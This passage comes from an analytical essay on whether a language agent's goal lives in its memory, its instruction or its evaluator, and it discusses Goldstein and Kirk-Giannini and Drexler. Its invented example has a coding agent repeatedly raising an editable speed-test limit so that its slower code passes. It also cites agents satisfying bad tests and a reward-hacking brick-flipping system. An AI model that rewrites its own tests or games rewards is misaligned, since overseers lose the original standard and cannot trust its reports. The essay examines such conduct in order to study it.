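An invented example illustrates the difference an editable criterion would make. A shop uses a coding agent to maintain the program that imports its orders. The agent's only standing instruction is to keep the program in good order. It writes notes after each job, keeps them for later jobs, and uses them to pick the next one. One acceptance test requires the program to import 10,000 orders within two seconds.

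In the lessons-only version, the shop's engineers keep the tests where the agent can read but not change them. In the editable version, the tests are in the agent's memory beside its notes. The agent may rewrite them, and nobody reviews the changes or keeps a copy of the originals.

The agent adds a check on every delivery address, which slows the import to three seconds, so the test fails. In its notes, the agent writes that accurate addresses matter more than speed. If it can't edit the tests, it will fail again by following this note unless it finds a faster way to check addresses or abandons the feature. If it can edit them, it can raise the limit to three seconds, pass, and keep the note as a lesson that worked.

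The next addition takes 4.5 seconds, and the agent raises the limit again. If each change raises the limit by 50%, the limit after $n$ changes is $2 \times 1.5^n$ seconds. Five changes bring it to more than 15 seconds, although no single change looks drastic compared with the limit before it. By then, nothing in the loop contains the original 2-second limit.

The swap tests would probably give different results for the two versions.

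| Change | Lessons only | Editable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the speed test with one for address checks, while the notes still favour speed | Failures reveal the new requirement, and the notes and code move towards address checks | The agent may adopt the new test, or use its old notes as a reason to restore the speed test |
| Someone replaces the notes with ones that favour address checks, while the speed test stays | The agent slows the import and fails, and later notes should return to speed unless they copy the new aim | The agent can relax the speed test, pass, and keep the new aim |

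In the editable version, the tests are part of the memory, so replacing them changes both the evaluator and the memory. An experimenter could still learn which part of the memory has more influence by checking whether the agent rewrites its notes to fit the tests or its tests to fit the notes. In either case, the goal would be in the memory. To redirect this agent permanently, an engineer would have to change both the notes and the tests or remove the agent's permission to edit the tests.

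An agent that is allowed to edit a test won't necessarily misuse that permission. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, how often an agent went along with a bad test depended on the model and the wording of the instruction. A model that treats acceptance tests as the customer's property might leave them alone even if it could change them.

Locking the tests also has a drawback. A faulty test can reject good code, as Reflexion's self-written tests showed, and an agent that could repair the test would not have to rewrite the code. The shop could get much of this benefit by letting the agent propose test changes for an engineer to approve. It could also put the two-second limit in the standing instruction, where the agent might ignore it but could no longer lose it through a series of edits.

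### Goals stored as readable text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe a language agent as a language model with one or more files of sentences that act as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The surrounding program gives the sentences these roles by determining how the model uses them. A person can learn the agent's goal by reading the sentences that act as desires. The argument requires only that the agent behave as though it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it has a mind.

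Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with goals that designers express as a reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent told in English to put the red brick on the blue one would understand that flipping it over didn't achieve the goal. Similarly, an agent told to open chests would collect only as many keys as it needed, because it could tell that keys were only a means of opening chests.

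This account fits Isabella's party well, since her intention was a readable sentence in her memory. The account's other examples are AutoGPT, a similar program called BabyAGI, and Voyager. Reflexion isn't among them, but the account can apply to it. In the desklamp task, the remark that the lamp is on desk 1 acts as a belief, and the resolution to go there acts as a plan. The task instruction acts as a desire, but it is outside the memory and the agent cannot rewrite it. On this view, a Reflexion agent does have a goal stored as readable text, but the goal is in the task instruction rather than in the reflections. Voyager's overall aim is also in its prompt.

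The program doesn't always specify a sentence's role. John's opening description says that he loves to help people and that he knows his neighbour well. The program stores both in the same way, so the model has to treat the first as a motive and the second as a fact. Reflexion leaves even more to the model, because a single reflection can mix an observation, a plan and a new requirement, as the advice to add dates and locations to the White Plains answer did.

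A readable goal may also fail to control what the agent does. Several of Zhong and colleagues' agents often satisfied bad tests even when explicitly told to follow the specification. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether the underlying model might secretly pursue goals of its own. They argue that because its weights don't change while the agent runs, it could pursue a long-term plan only by writing the plan into memory, where people could read it. That is a reasonable reply about secret plans, but a tendency to satisfy visible tests needs no stored plan, because the same weights can produce it in every trial.

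### Memory as a sign of agency

People sometimes treat lasting memory as a sign that a system is an agent with its own goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support part of this idea. They say that language models alone cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans, and that the surrounding program turns them into full planning agents. Scaling such an agent up to general intelligence would require enough memory to represent and update long-term plans.

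This makes memory important for pursuing a goal over time, but it doesn't show where the goal comes from. A navigation program can use years of remembered road closures to choose a route, but the driver still sets the destination.

Drexler (2019) makes a corresponding point about evaluators in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that the developers, the reinforcement learning system and the agent it trains each have their own purpose. Rewards tell the learning system how to adjust the agent, but they "are not sources of value for agents". For example, researchers who trained agents on several Atari games could not simply add up the scores from different games, and had to keep adjusting the rewards so that training worked across games. Rewards that engineers keep rescaling to help training are unlikely to be what the agent itself values.

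He also points out that such systems usually pool experience from many copies of an agent. One copy may take an action that lowers its own reward but gives the learning system useful information. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* later made a similar argument based on how reward shapes a network. Neither argument refutes the reward hypothesis, since some reward could still represent an agent's goal even if the agent doesn't value the one that trained it.

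In a Reflexion loop with a fixed external evaluator, the verdict helps determine which lessons the self-reflection model writes. By Drexler's reasoning, this alone doesn't make a passing verdict the goal of the actor or of the memory, which stores the results of the improvement process. The comparison is loose, because Drexler was writing about agents trained by a separate system, whereas in Reflexion the same language model can both act and write the reflections. The actor may also read about its failures, which training with a conventional reward signal doesn't require an agent to do.

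Drexler accepts that developers can collapse the levels he separates, and warns that reinforcement learning could still drive harmful behaviour. His example is a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The coding agent with editable tests collapses the levels differently, because it can rewrite the standard meant to guide its improvement.

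Drexler also suggests using systems without memory to make it harder for several advanced AI systems to collude. Fixed copies would work on separate problems, so none could base a decision on earlier decisions. This would remove an opportunity to pursue an aim over time, wherever the aim came from.

For a loop with a lasting memory and a fixed external evaluator, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account suggests that the goal is found in the instruction, and Drexler's gives reason not to infer it from the evaluator's verdict. Neither account supports the inference that an agent's memory sets its goal because the agent remembers. If engineers erased such an agent's memory and gave it the same instruction, they should expect it to lose skills and information before it lost its goal.
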